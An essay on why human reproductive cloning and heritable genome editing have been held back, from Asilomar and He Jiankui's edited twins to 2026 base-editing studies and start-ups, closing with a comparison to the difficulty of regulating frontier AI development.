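Scientists have used about 900 embryos to produce eight cloned monkeys that lived. In the 2019 experiment, each monkey took 65 embryos and 13 surrogate mothers. A clinic that had the same success rate with people would need 13 women for every baby, and most of them would not become pregnant or would lose the pregnancy. By comparison, an IVF patient of 35 has about a 30 per cent chance of a birth per cycle.

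The result in the last row of the table looks much better, but it required a second, ordinary embryo. Liao and colleagues took the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which become the body, and put them inside an ordinary embryo whose inner cells they had removed, so that a normal placenta could form. In a clinic, this would use up an ordinary human embryo for every transfer. One birth from 11 transfers is also too few to establish a rate.

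The monkeys cloned in 2018 came from fetal cells, and the same team got no healthy babies from adult cells. An adult who wants to clone himself can only supply adult cells. Mitalipov told Courthouse News at the time that he expected human attempts with adult cells to fail, and advised against even thinking about them. Cloning is further behind in other primates. According to *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts*, a 2025 paper on marmosets, cloned embryos of that species have developed poorly.

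Difficulty best explains why there is no cloned child, but it does not explain as well why nobody tries. Edwards and Steptoe worked through years of failure because they wanted the result, as did the Roslin team.

### Who would want one

By the time Dolly was born, medicine could already help most people who could not have children. A man with very few sperm could have a genetic child through IVF with a single injected sperm, and people with no usable eggs or sperm could turn to donors. Cloning would offer something new only to people who insist on a genetic link and have no other way to get one, and to people who want a copy of a particular person.

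Scientists also lost their reason to improve the technique. They had wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells that a patient's immune system would accept. In 2007 two teams showed that they could turn ordinary human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos, and most laboratories preferred this simpler method. Without it, hundreds of groups might now be making cloned human embryos, which is the first half of reproductive cloning.

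Even so, demand can't have been close to zero. The 7 per cent of Americans who told pollsters in 1997 that they would clone themselves amount to millions of people, and a clinic would need only a few. Grieving owners paid Sooam Biotech, a South Korean company, about $100,000 to clone a dog, and the company had cloned about 800 for private owners and government agencies by the time Vice described it. Some of those owners would surely have paid more to clone a child. But dog cloning causes harms, including failed pregnancies in other dogs, that few people would accept for a woman.

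### Skilled people and willing people

Karpf thinks no one has cloned a human being because it would endanger the careers of the whole team, especially the junior researchers, whom nobody would hire again. The Center for Genetics and Society's list of opponents also includes 40 Nobel laureates, who declared that no responsible scientist supports cloning a human being, and the National Academy of Sciences, which asked for a legal ban with substantial penalties. Scientists seldom ask for criminal law in their own field. Many of those who condemned reproductive cloning hoped to protect research cloning, so their statements may have been partly tactical.

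Career penalties can't have deterred the Raëlians, who had no scientific careers to lose. Antinori and Zavos were fertility doctors who publicized their plans. But none of them had the skill to clone a child. Mitalipov had the skill and worked in a state with no cloning law, but he never transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, and as far as is known he never wanted to. For most of this period, the scientists who came closest to being able to clone a child were unwilling to do it. Law, professional disapproval and the grim results in animals all helped keep them apart from the people who were willing but lacked the skill, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

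The four explanations lead to different predictions. If difficulty is the main obstacle, attempts should begin once scientists can clone monkeys from adult cells about as reliably as cattle. If the law is the main obstacle, the first attempt should come from a clinic in a country without a ban, as when John Zhang took mitochondrial donation to Mexico. Nobody has done this with cloning, which counts against the law as the main cause, though the low odds of success would have deterred a doctor like Zhang in any country. To test demand, somebody could ask pet-cloning companies and fertility clinics how often people enquire about cloning a relative. If almost nobody does, there has been little demand for the rules to restrain.

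The easiest explanation to test is that scientists fear for their careers, because at least one skilled researcher, Hwang, had already lost his. He founded Sooam after his disgrace and became one of the world's most experienced cloners of dogs, yet there is no sign that he tried to clone a child. He may have held back because South Korea forbids it, or because skill with dogs may not carry over to primate eggs. Still, his case suggests that fear for an academic career is not the whole explanation.

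### Spare bodies in 2026

The nearest thing to a new attempt came in March 2026. R3 Bio, a Californian start-up, told Wired that it had raised money to develop monkey bodies without brains to replace laboratory animals (*A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow ‘Organ Sacks’ to Replace Animal Testing*, 2026). A week later MIT Technology Review reported that its founder, John Schloendorn, had also been pitching "brainless clones" of people as replacement bodies for the old or ill. According to Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*, the company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", although a co-founder reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions".

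By August, R3 said on its website that it worked only with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates (quoted in Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately*, 2026). The statement did not address whether the reports were accurate.

A brainless body is not a cloned child, and *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) seriously considers a version of the idea. It discusses using stem cells to grow bodies with no capacity for consciousness as a source of organs, though it regards the ethical concerns about human ones as substantial. The R3 affair still bears on Greely's puzzle because, if the report is right, some rich people remain interested in copies of themselves, and somebody was raising the idea with investors in private. Antinori and Zavos spoke openly to the press in 2001, whereas R3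 denied the report in 2026. A strong taboo would explain that difference, though so would a false report. If the taboo is the reason, part of the answer to the puzzle may be that people still interested in cloning now keep quiet about it.

Jose Cibelli, who tried to clone human embryos in the early 2000s, told MIT Technology Review that cloning a person faced legal and safety barriers. He said that without an artificial womb, a woman would have to agree to carry a fetus she knew was abnormal.

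In the year's other cloning story, Bryan Johnson, a wealthy American who spends heavily on trying not to age, misleadingly announced in July 2026 that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”*, explains that he had stored some of his own reprogrammed stem cells. The Express Tribune's *Bryan Johnson claims he has 'cloned' himself using stem cells* (2026) reports that Johnson later clarified that this was not a human clone. He hopes to grow replacement organs from the cells, which nobody can yet do reliably. Reprogramming drew scientists away from cloned embryos nearly twenty years ago, and it appears to be legal almost everywhere.

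## Germline editing: summits, moratorium calls and the 2018 births

In 2018 He Jiankui arranged pregnancies with edited embryos, less than three years after the organisers of an international summit had called that step irresponsible. Germline editing therefore shows how well professional restraint works when a scientist is able and willing to ignore it. Human cloning has not provided that test because, as far as anyone knows, no scientist with the skill to clone a person has ever wanted to. The scientists who asked for restraint on germline editing had in mind an earlier halt that had held.

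### The halt of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes to people, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking everyone else to hold off from two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had considered the risks. The first was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins, and the second was putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They urged caution with other animal DNA and asked for no limits on the rest of the field.

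The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, with a few dissenters, to replace it with a scale of precautions. The more dangerous an experiment looked, the better sealed the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments scientists had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. In June 1976 the NIH turned the agreement into guidelines for the researchers it funded, so a scientist who broke them could lose a grant. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of the decade because the feared accidents had not happened.

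Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the halt. Complying with it was fairly easy because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another and mostly depended on the same public funders, and everybody knew which meeting would end it. The agreement satisfied biologists more than it satisfied people living near their laboratories. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 1976 and did not let them resume until February 1977, under its own ordinance.

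The organisers of Asilomar limited the agenda to laboratory safety and excluded the question of whether anyone should change human genes. By 2015, CRISPR had made that question urgent.

### Washington, 2015

Two groups of scientists published appeals within a week of each other in March 2015. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three others asked for a voluntary halt that would also cover laboratory research on embryos, because they feared that public anger over edited babies would damage treatments for people already born. Lanphier ran the gene-editing company Sangamo and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body for cell and gene therapy. Greely's group, writing in *Science*, objected only to making edited babies. Its members included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

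A month later Junjiu Huang's team in Guangzhou published the first report of edited human embryos. The team used embryos with an extra set of chromosomes, which cannot develop into a child. It injected 86, tested 54 and found the intended repair in only four. Some of the changes were in the wrong places.

The American academies of sciences and medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences convened a summit in Washington that December, and Baltimore chaired the organising committee. At the end of the meeting, the committee issued a statement in its own name. It said that research on embryos should continue under the usual rules, as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy. Going further would be irresponsible, it said, until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The statement had no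 legal force. The committee avoided the word "moratorium" and did not explain who would measure the consensus or whether one country's consensus would be enough.

American scientists acted on the permission for research. In August 2017 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon reported that it had edited human embryos to correct a mutation that causes heart disease, though Dieter Egli and others doubted that the data showed a correction. As far as is known, nobody in the United States transferred an edited embryo.

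In February 2017 a committee of the two American academies concluded that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight, if the parents had no reasonable alternative. It asked for continuing public participation, a weaker condition than the consensus the summit had asked for. Despite the report's many conditions, He Jiankui read it as encouragement, according to J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science who interviewed him at length.

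### The experiment in Shenzhen

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had a doctorate from Rice University and had spent time at Stanford, but he had no medical qualification. Provincial investigators found that he began to assemble his team in June 2016. He recruited eight couples through an HIV support group. In each, the man had the virus and the woman did not. One couple later dropped out.

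His target was CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter immune cells. About one person in a hundred of northern European descent inherits two copies that lack the same 32 letters of DNA, and is highly resistant to infection. The team injected CRISPR into the eggs along with the sperm. It was meant to cut the gene, which the cell's faulty repair would then disable.

The editing offered the children little benefit. The team washed the sperm, which removes nearly all the risk that a father passes on HIV, so the editing could at most protect the children from catching it later in life, and people can already protect themselves in other ways. Losing CCR5 may also make some other infections, such as West Nile virus, more dangerous.

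A court later found that He Jiankui's team had forged its ethics documents. The team had an approval form dated March 2017 in the name of a private Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee, but the hospital denied that the committee had ever met to discuss the project. Chinese clinics could not offer IVF to men with HIV, so other men gave blood samples in the husbands' place. The consent forms described the project as AIDS vaccine development. He Jiankui did not enter the trial in China's public register until 8 November 2018, about twenty months after he started recruiting.

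He Jiankui told the Associated Press that his team edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 in six attempts before it achieved the twin pregnancy. The twins, whom he called Lulu and Nana, were born that autumn. Neither has the natural 32-letter deletion. Nana has both copies of the gene disrupted, in ways that nobody had studied in a person. Lulu has one normal copy and one that lacks 15 letters, so she can probably still catch HIV. The team had seen the incomplete edit and one possible change elsewhere in her genome before the transfer, and went ahead with the parents' agreement. The data also suggest that the twins' cells do not all carry the same edits.

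#### Who knew

Jon Cohen of *Science* later called the people who knew in advance a "circle of trust". Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice, was with him in China when some of the volunteers gave consent. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018, replied that he disapproved and asked not to hear more. At Stanford, Matthew Porteus tried to talk He Jiankui out of the plan, and Stephen Quake, who had supervised him there, advised him to get proper ethical approval. John Zhang, the doctor who had taken mitochondrial donation to Mexico, had discussed going into business with him.

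None of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan alerted the Chinese authorities or the public before the births. Several had objected in private, the only kind of sanction the summit statement left them, but he wanted to be first and went ahead. Asilomar's rules, by contrast, had NIH backing within sixteen months. There was also no office to which a worried colleague could report a plan to edit a baby. Stanford investigated its own staff and cleared them in 2019.

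#### Hong Kong and the court

On 25 November 2018, two days before the second summit was to open in Hong Kong, Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the entry in the trial register and published it. The Associated Press, which had been following the project under an agreement with He Jiankui, released its own story within hours. He Jiankui had emailed the news to Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, a few days earlier.

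He Jiankui presented his data to the summit on 28 November and mentioned a second pregnancy. More than 120 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter. Baltimore, again the chair, called the experiment "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In their closing statement, the organisers described the work as irresponsible and recommended an independent investigation. In line with the 2017 report, they wrote that the risks were still too great for clinical trials but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

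Chinese health ministry standards from 2003 already forbade clinics to manipulate the genes of embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* reports that he was also fined three million yuan (about $430,000) and that the court confirmed the birth of a third edited baby.

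The legislature then closed the legal gap with a criminal provision, in force since March 2021, against placing an edited or cloned human embryo in a body. It carries up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in the most serious. He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. Stein (2025) reported that by August 2025 he had gone "from repentant to defiant" and promised to resume work on edited babies.

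### The moratorium that nobody adopted

On 13 March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of germline editing. They included Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and, once more, Paul Berg. Every country would promise to allow no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Laboratory research and treatments that do not affect descendants would be exempt. After that period, each country could decide for itself whether to allow a particular use, if it first announced its intention, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, judged in public whether the use was justified, and established that its own society broadly agreed.

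If governments had accepted the plan at once and one of them had given notice on the day the five years ended, the first permitted pregnancy could have begun in March 2026. Any country could still have prohibited the practice permanently. The plan called for voluntary national pledges, on the grounds that a treaty would be too cumbersome, and suggested that a small international body, perhaps under the World Health Organization (WHO), could co-ordinate them.

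Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, supported the call, but some leading scientists objected. Doudna thought it largely repeated what researchers had been asking for since 2015, and she preferred strict regulation. Baltimore disliked the word "moratorium" because it suggested firm rules that would be hard to adjust as the science improved. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long a halt should last, who would enforce it and who would decide to lift it.

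The proposal answered the first of Daley's questions and partly answered the last, since each government would decide for its own territory. It included no real means of enforcement, because a government that broke its pledge would have faced only the disapproval of others. The summit statements were no more enforceable, and they did not even ask governments to promise anything. No government made the pledge in the form proposed.

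The academies and the Royal Society instead set up an international commission to describe the pathway that the Hong Kong organisers had wanted. In September 2020 it concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy until scientists could make the intended change reliably and without unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. For the first uses, the disease had to be serious and caused by a single gene, the edit had to produce a version of the gene that is common in healthy people, and the parents had to have no other way, or hardly any, to have an unaffected genetic child. Embryos without the disease were not to be edited. The commission also asked for an international channel for reporting rogue experiments, which had been missing in 2018.

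The WHO moved faster than the commission in one respect. In July 2019 its director-general asked regulators everywhere to allow no further clinical work until the implications had been properly considered. The WHO's framework of July 2021 covered reporting channels, trial registers and the problem of clinics that move abroad, but it only advised governments.

The request to regulators soon applied to one case. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, told *Nature* that he planned to transfer edited embryos. He first wanted to disable CCR5 for women with HIV, and later to correct a deafness gene for deaf couples whose children would all inherit their deafness. He had the skill, and Russian law was unclear, but he intended to apply for permission. In October the health ministry said that clinical use would be premature, citing the WHO's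 position. He also had trouble finding a couple who were sure they wanted the procedure, and no pregnancy followed.

Much of the third summit, held in London in March 2023, concerned treatments for people already born, such as one for sickle cell disease, and who could afford them. Several groups presented evidence that CRISPR cuts make embryos lose whole pieces of chromosomes. The organisers' statement was blunter than the two before it: "Heritable human genome editing remains unacceptable at this time." They added that the safety standards and the rules for responsible use did not yet exist, and they mentioned no pathway to trials.

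In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year international halt. Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing the lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. They want the halt to last "at least the next 10 years" and until society reaches a consensus, which moves the earliest end from 2035 to 2036. The members of these bodies mostly develop treatments that are not inherited, and another scandal could hurt their business, as Lanphier feared in 2015. This business interest is a reason to expect them to campaign hard, but it hardly bears on whether they are right about the risks.

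### Seventy-five prohibitions

In 2014, before the first summit, Motoko Araki and Tetsuya Ishii examined the rules of 39 countries and found that 29 banned germline editing for reproduction, 25 by law and four through guidelines. Baylis and colleagues published a larger survey in 2020. Of 106 countries, 96 had relevant policy documents. Of those 96 countries, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly permitted it. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions: Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates.

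The count of 75 countries mixes criminal statutes with ministry guidelines and professional codes, and by that measure China already had a prohibition when He Jiankui started his experiment. The rise from 29 to 75 does not mean that 46 countries passed new laws, because the two surveys covered different sets of countries. Many of the European prohibitions date from the 1990s. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which about thirty states have ratified, forbids any intervention meant to change the genome of descendants. Most of these laws therefore came long before CRISPR, when a government lost nothing by prohibiting something nobody could do. The important exceptions are the American budget rider of 2015 and China's law of 2021, which legislators adopted once the technique existed.

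South Africa came closest to breaking the pattern. In 2024 its National Health Research Ethics Council included a section on heritable editing in its national research guidelines, which some scholars read as the world's first official permission. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected that nobody had consulted the public, and the council withdrew the section in 2025. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes the national dialogue that followed in Pretoria in October 2026, where participants reached no decision.

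The law in South Africa is still uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether the section of the National Health Act that prohibits reproductive cloning also covers editing. The council maintains that neither the Act nor its guidelines authorise editing as a therapy. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argued in Pretoria that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should extend to editing, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. He relied on a recent court ruling on choosing a child's sex in IVF. If a court accepted his argument, the country might permit editing without a vote in parliament.

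### Companies looking for a country

In the summer of 2025, Manhattan Project became the first company to announce publicly that it meant to make edited babies. Cathy Tie, the biotechnology entrepreneur who named it and who had briefly been married to He Jiankui, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Greely replied on the same network that when a company moves fast and breaks things in reproduction, it harms babies.

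Bootstrap Bio was more discreet. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report, based on information for investors, that the company might start pregnancies in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, out of reach of American regulators. The company ran out of money before it could try.

Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best funded of these firms. Its backers include Sam Altman, his husband Oliver Mulherin and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to The Independent, the company was considering tests in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries that Baylis and colleagues list with exceptions. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, a former student of Doudna's, insists that the work is still preclinical, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations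 in Ethics. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) quotes him as saying that preventive editing could become one of the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe".

Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, as Undark (2026) reported, and she started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. Greely explains in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that no federal statute forbids editing an embryo in the laboratory, though some states forbid it, and that the FDA's authority begins when a doctor puts the embryo into a woman. To implant an edited embryo in the United States, Origin would therefore need an approval that the FDA is barred from considering.

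Tie's proposed workaround is to use several states' "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The plan looks weak because most of these laws cover only drugs that have already passed a first safety trial, and no embryo edit can do so while the rider lasts. States also cannot suspend federal drug law. Stein found that Origin was still testing its methods on cells in September 2026.

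### Base editing in 2026

Whether these companies ever need a country depends partly on base-editing experiments that two academic groups published in 2026.

*Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026) examines what the gene NANOG does in the first week of life. The researchers disabled it in donated embryos in Britain, so the embryos could never have become children, but the study's counts are the clearest available measure of how well base editing works.

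| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Injected embryos that began to form a blastocyst, the stage at which clinics usually transfer | 12 of 28 |
| Samples from those embryos with the intended edit | 39 of 46 |
| – in both copies of the gene | 17 |
| – in one copy, or in only some of the cells | 22 |
| Blastocysts with the intended change and no other at the target | 2 of 12 |
| Samples with lost pieces of chromosome | 0 of 23 |

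Embryos survived at close to the usual rate for IVF, and the absence of chromosome damage is a great improvement on CRISPR. In the other ten blastocysts, the editor also changed a neighbouring DNA letter. This was harmless here because the gene's product stayed the same, but a similar error in another gene might cause harm. At these success rates, a couple with ten fertilised eggs could expect about four blastocysts, of which fewer than one on average would have only the intended change.

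Egli's group at Columbia posted its own results on 1 June, under a title that described development "without chromosomal alterations". Slaughter (2026), in *Article Watch, August 2026*, reports that embryos stopped developing when the team injected genetic instructions for making the editor, but developed normally when it injected the finished protein. Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, notes that unwanted edits elsewhere in the genome varied a good deal with the guide molecule that aims the editor.

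The peer-reviewed paper, published in *Nature* on 9 September, was less reassuring than the June version. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that large deletions occurred, though much more rarely than with CRISPR. In some experiments, when the team edited the egg before its first division, every cell of the embryo inherited the change. In others, the editor kept making changes as the embryo grew, which left a mixture of different cells. A company that had relied on the June version would have underestimated the danger. Stepan Jerabek, the lead author, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the team wanted to understand how embryos repair their DNA, not to develop a method for modifying people.

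Mixed embryos are hard for a clinic to detect because it can test only a few cells. Suppose a fifth of an embryo's cells missed the edit and the laboratory takes five cells at random. The chance that all five carry the edit is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so about one such embryo in three would pass as fully edited. Real biopsies are less reliable because they come from the outer layer that forms the placenta. Testing every cell would show whether the edit reached all of them but would destroy the embryo, as Michèle Ramsay and Janine Scholefield told the meeting in Pretoria. They added that an edit against liver disease might do nothing if the unedited cells formed the liver.

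The Columbia work also divided scientists over what they had agreed. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that Egli's team may have broken it. The record does not quite support her. The 2015 organisers had explicitly allowed such research, Mitalipov's group had done it in 2017 and Egli's own in 2020, and Chinese teams have used base editing on embryos since 2017. The actual agreement was about pregnancies, and Egli has not broken it. He expects his results to discourage clinics, but the preprint's funders included Genomic Prediction, which sells polygenic screening, so at least one company with customers in fertility clinics was interested in the work.

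### Why there have been no more births

No verified birth from an edited embryo has followed the third Chinese child in 2019, although the tools have become cheaper and better in the seven years since. The main evidence against crediting the summits is that He Jiankui knew what the 2015 organisers had written, was in contact with several leading scientists, and went ahead anyway. The statements did make it easy for everybody to condemn him afterwards, and they probably helped in Moscow, where officials who had to answer Rebrikov could point to a position that the WHO had already taken. Advice of this kind seems to work when somebody with power over the scientist adopts it.

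Criminal law is a more plausible explanation for the lack of further births in China. He Jiankui has the skill, says he wants to continue and has been free since 2022, but no further pregnancy is known. The threat of seven years in prison is the most likely reason, though he must also find doctors and couples willing to trust him. The law explains less about why no births are known from anyone else's work. In December 2018 a fertility clinic in Dubai asked He Jiankui for training in embryo editing, but no birth is known to have resulted. A company with nearly 30 million dollars could find a willing government, or an inattentive one as John Zhang did in Mexico, if it had a method it trusted.

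So unsolved safety problems are probably the main reason for the restraint at present, and the small number of families who need editing also contributes. Consistent with this, the companies Preventive and Origin are spending their money on laboratory work, and neither has announced a date for a first pregnancy. This restraint weakens as experiments succeed. Loss of whole chromosomes was common with CRISPR in 2020 but rare with base editing in 2026. If mixed embryos become equally rare, the remaining obstacles will be a budget rider that Congress must renew every year, a Chinese criminal law, and prohibitions elsewhere that almost nobody with the skill has yet had a reason to test.

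## How frontier AI differs from fertility medicine

Fertility medicine was easier to regulate because the work took place in clinics and moved no faster than pregnancies. Its forbidden forms also earned little money, and armies had no interest in it. A rule copied from fertility medicine could therefore fail for frontier AI even if legislators worded it just as well. But AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because nobody can train the strongest models without an enormous number of scarce chips.

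### What an inspector can see

Every IVF pregnancy begins with an embryo transfer in a clinic. In Britain that clinic needs a licence, and the HFEA collects and checks data on every treatment there. It also publishes each of its decisions on mitochondrial donation. To cheat, a clinic would have to deceive its patients and embryologists as well as the inspectors.

A frontier data centre is too large to hide, but it is much harder to tell what its chips are doing. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, notes that anyone can recognise a nuclear power plant soon after building starts, whereas a data centre that trains an AI model may look just like one that updates a search engine. An AI inspector would depend on the company's records, as the HFEA depends on a clinic's, but there would be no patients to notice that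 something was wrong. How a model is used is even harder to inspect, because anyone who has downloaded it can run it on their own machines.

Fertility law could also specify what it controlled. *Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the 2008 amendments let ministers permit changes to an egg's or embryo's DNA only to stop a mother passing on "serious mitochondrial disease". A court could decide fairly easily whether a doctor had made such a change. An AI model that helps a programmer repair a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it, and the two requests may look almost identical. AI Impacts doubts that legislators can draw the right boundary around something so loosely defined.

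Regulators could limit the amount of computation used to train a model. Like Warnock's fourteen days, this is a number that an inspector can check without settling any deep question. But a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, whereas a fourteen-day embryo in 2026 is at the same stage as one in 1990. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as one estimate for image recognition found, the limit would allow the equivalent of sixteen times as much after three years. Legislators would have to keep lowering it, and the British Parliament has thoroughly revised its fertility statute only once in 36 years.

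### Seven years against three months

Fertility medicine gives slow feedback. A pregnancy takes nine months, and Davis reports that the Newcastle team will offer assessments up to the age of five to children born through its treatment. This delay frustrated doctors but helped regulators, because even a less careful clinic had to wait for pregnancies and could not get far ahead while a committee deliberated. AI developers, by contrast, can test a new model within days of training it, and they are adding computing power quickly. According to *AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months.

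The difference is clearest when the wait for mitochondrial donation is compared with the time other developers need to catch up with a leading AI model. In November 2010, researchers asked the British government to use its power to legalise the treatment. *Mitochondrial donation*, a history by the Lily Foundation, a charity for affected families, dates the first approval of a patient to February 2018, 87 months later.

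The strongest AI models are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer's own service. Other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares the two kinds on a common scale of test scores. For each downloadable model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score a closed American model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry 2026).

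Suppose a company finishes a model in January 2027 and must wait 87 months for approval, under a rule that only its own government imposes. The company could not release the model until April 2034. But if the lag stays at three months, people anywhere, including in that country, could download an equally good model by April 2027. For the remaining 84 months, the rule would keep the company's model off the market while anyone could still get the same abilities from another model. The table gives the same calculation for shorter waits.

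| Length of the wait | Share of it before a comparable downloadable model exists, overall | The same for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, the pause proposed in 2023 | About half | All of it |
| 17 months, from Britain's mitochondrial donation rules to the first clinic licence | About 18 per cent | About 38 per cent |
| 87 months, from the researchers' request to the first approved patient | About 3 per cent | About 7 per cent |

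Comparing the lag with the 87-month wait is harsh, because the Newcastle team spent much of that time on experiments that any careful clinic would have wanted. But even 17 months is several times as long as the lag.

The rule's effect depends on which country adopts it. An American rule would leave the developer of Kimi free to continue. A Chinese rule would not apply to the leading closed models, and the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind them. A rule that bound only one company would have the least effect, because its closed competitors would probably match its models before any downloadable model did.

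A government that stopped a model on the day its training ended might gain more than three months, because Raschka counts from public release and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Keeping a model private could also slow developers of downloadable models, who may learn from the answers of closed ones. But three months is already a generous estimate, because Kimi's weights became public only 64 days after a closed model reached the same score.

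In spring 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but this gap agrees with other estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

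Holding the model back did not prevent others from matching it, but in those five months the chosen defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. A short delay can therefore be worthwhile if someone uses it to get work done, roughly as the Newcastle team did while Parliament consulted.

The lag of open-weight models does not always shrink. In the studies collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the overall lag averaged about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Both lags are far shorter than any approval process in the fertility record.

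Distance also made fertility bans harder to evade, but it can't do the same for a rule about software. Italians who wanted donor eggs had to pay for flights and hotels, and each couple needed treatment at a clinic. John Zhang had to take embryos and a patient to Mexico. A downloaded model is more like the data file that British couples send to New Jersey, except that one model file can serve everyone and its developer can't recall the copies.

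### Money and armies

The uses of fertility technology that stayed forbidden made little money. NIHR Newcastle BRC, a publicly funded research centre, lists a £4.5 million award among the milestones of the Newcastle work on mitochondrial donation, and the best-funded embryo-editing company has raised less than $30 million. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* puts Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, which exceeds the Newcastle award every hour.

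Ordinary IVF became a large business and was the part of the field that grew tenfold under British licensing. Similarly, in the United States, the loss of federal grants hardly affected clinics with paying patients. This evidence suggests that the rules constrained the field most where there was the least money to be made. That is a bad sign for a halt on AI, but less so for conditions that companies can meet while they continue selling.

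In a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, Maas wrote that AI largely lacked three features that had helped restrain past technologies: long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Figures since then largely support his first point. AI companies now sell each model while they develop the next, so investors need not wait for transformative AI to see revenue.

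Control by a single institution is a less clear-cut case. No one body owns frontier AI, but it has few developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five of the world's top frontier companies. Five rivals can't decide to stop as easily as one ministry can, but they are far easier to bring together than all the world's fertility clinics.

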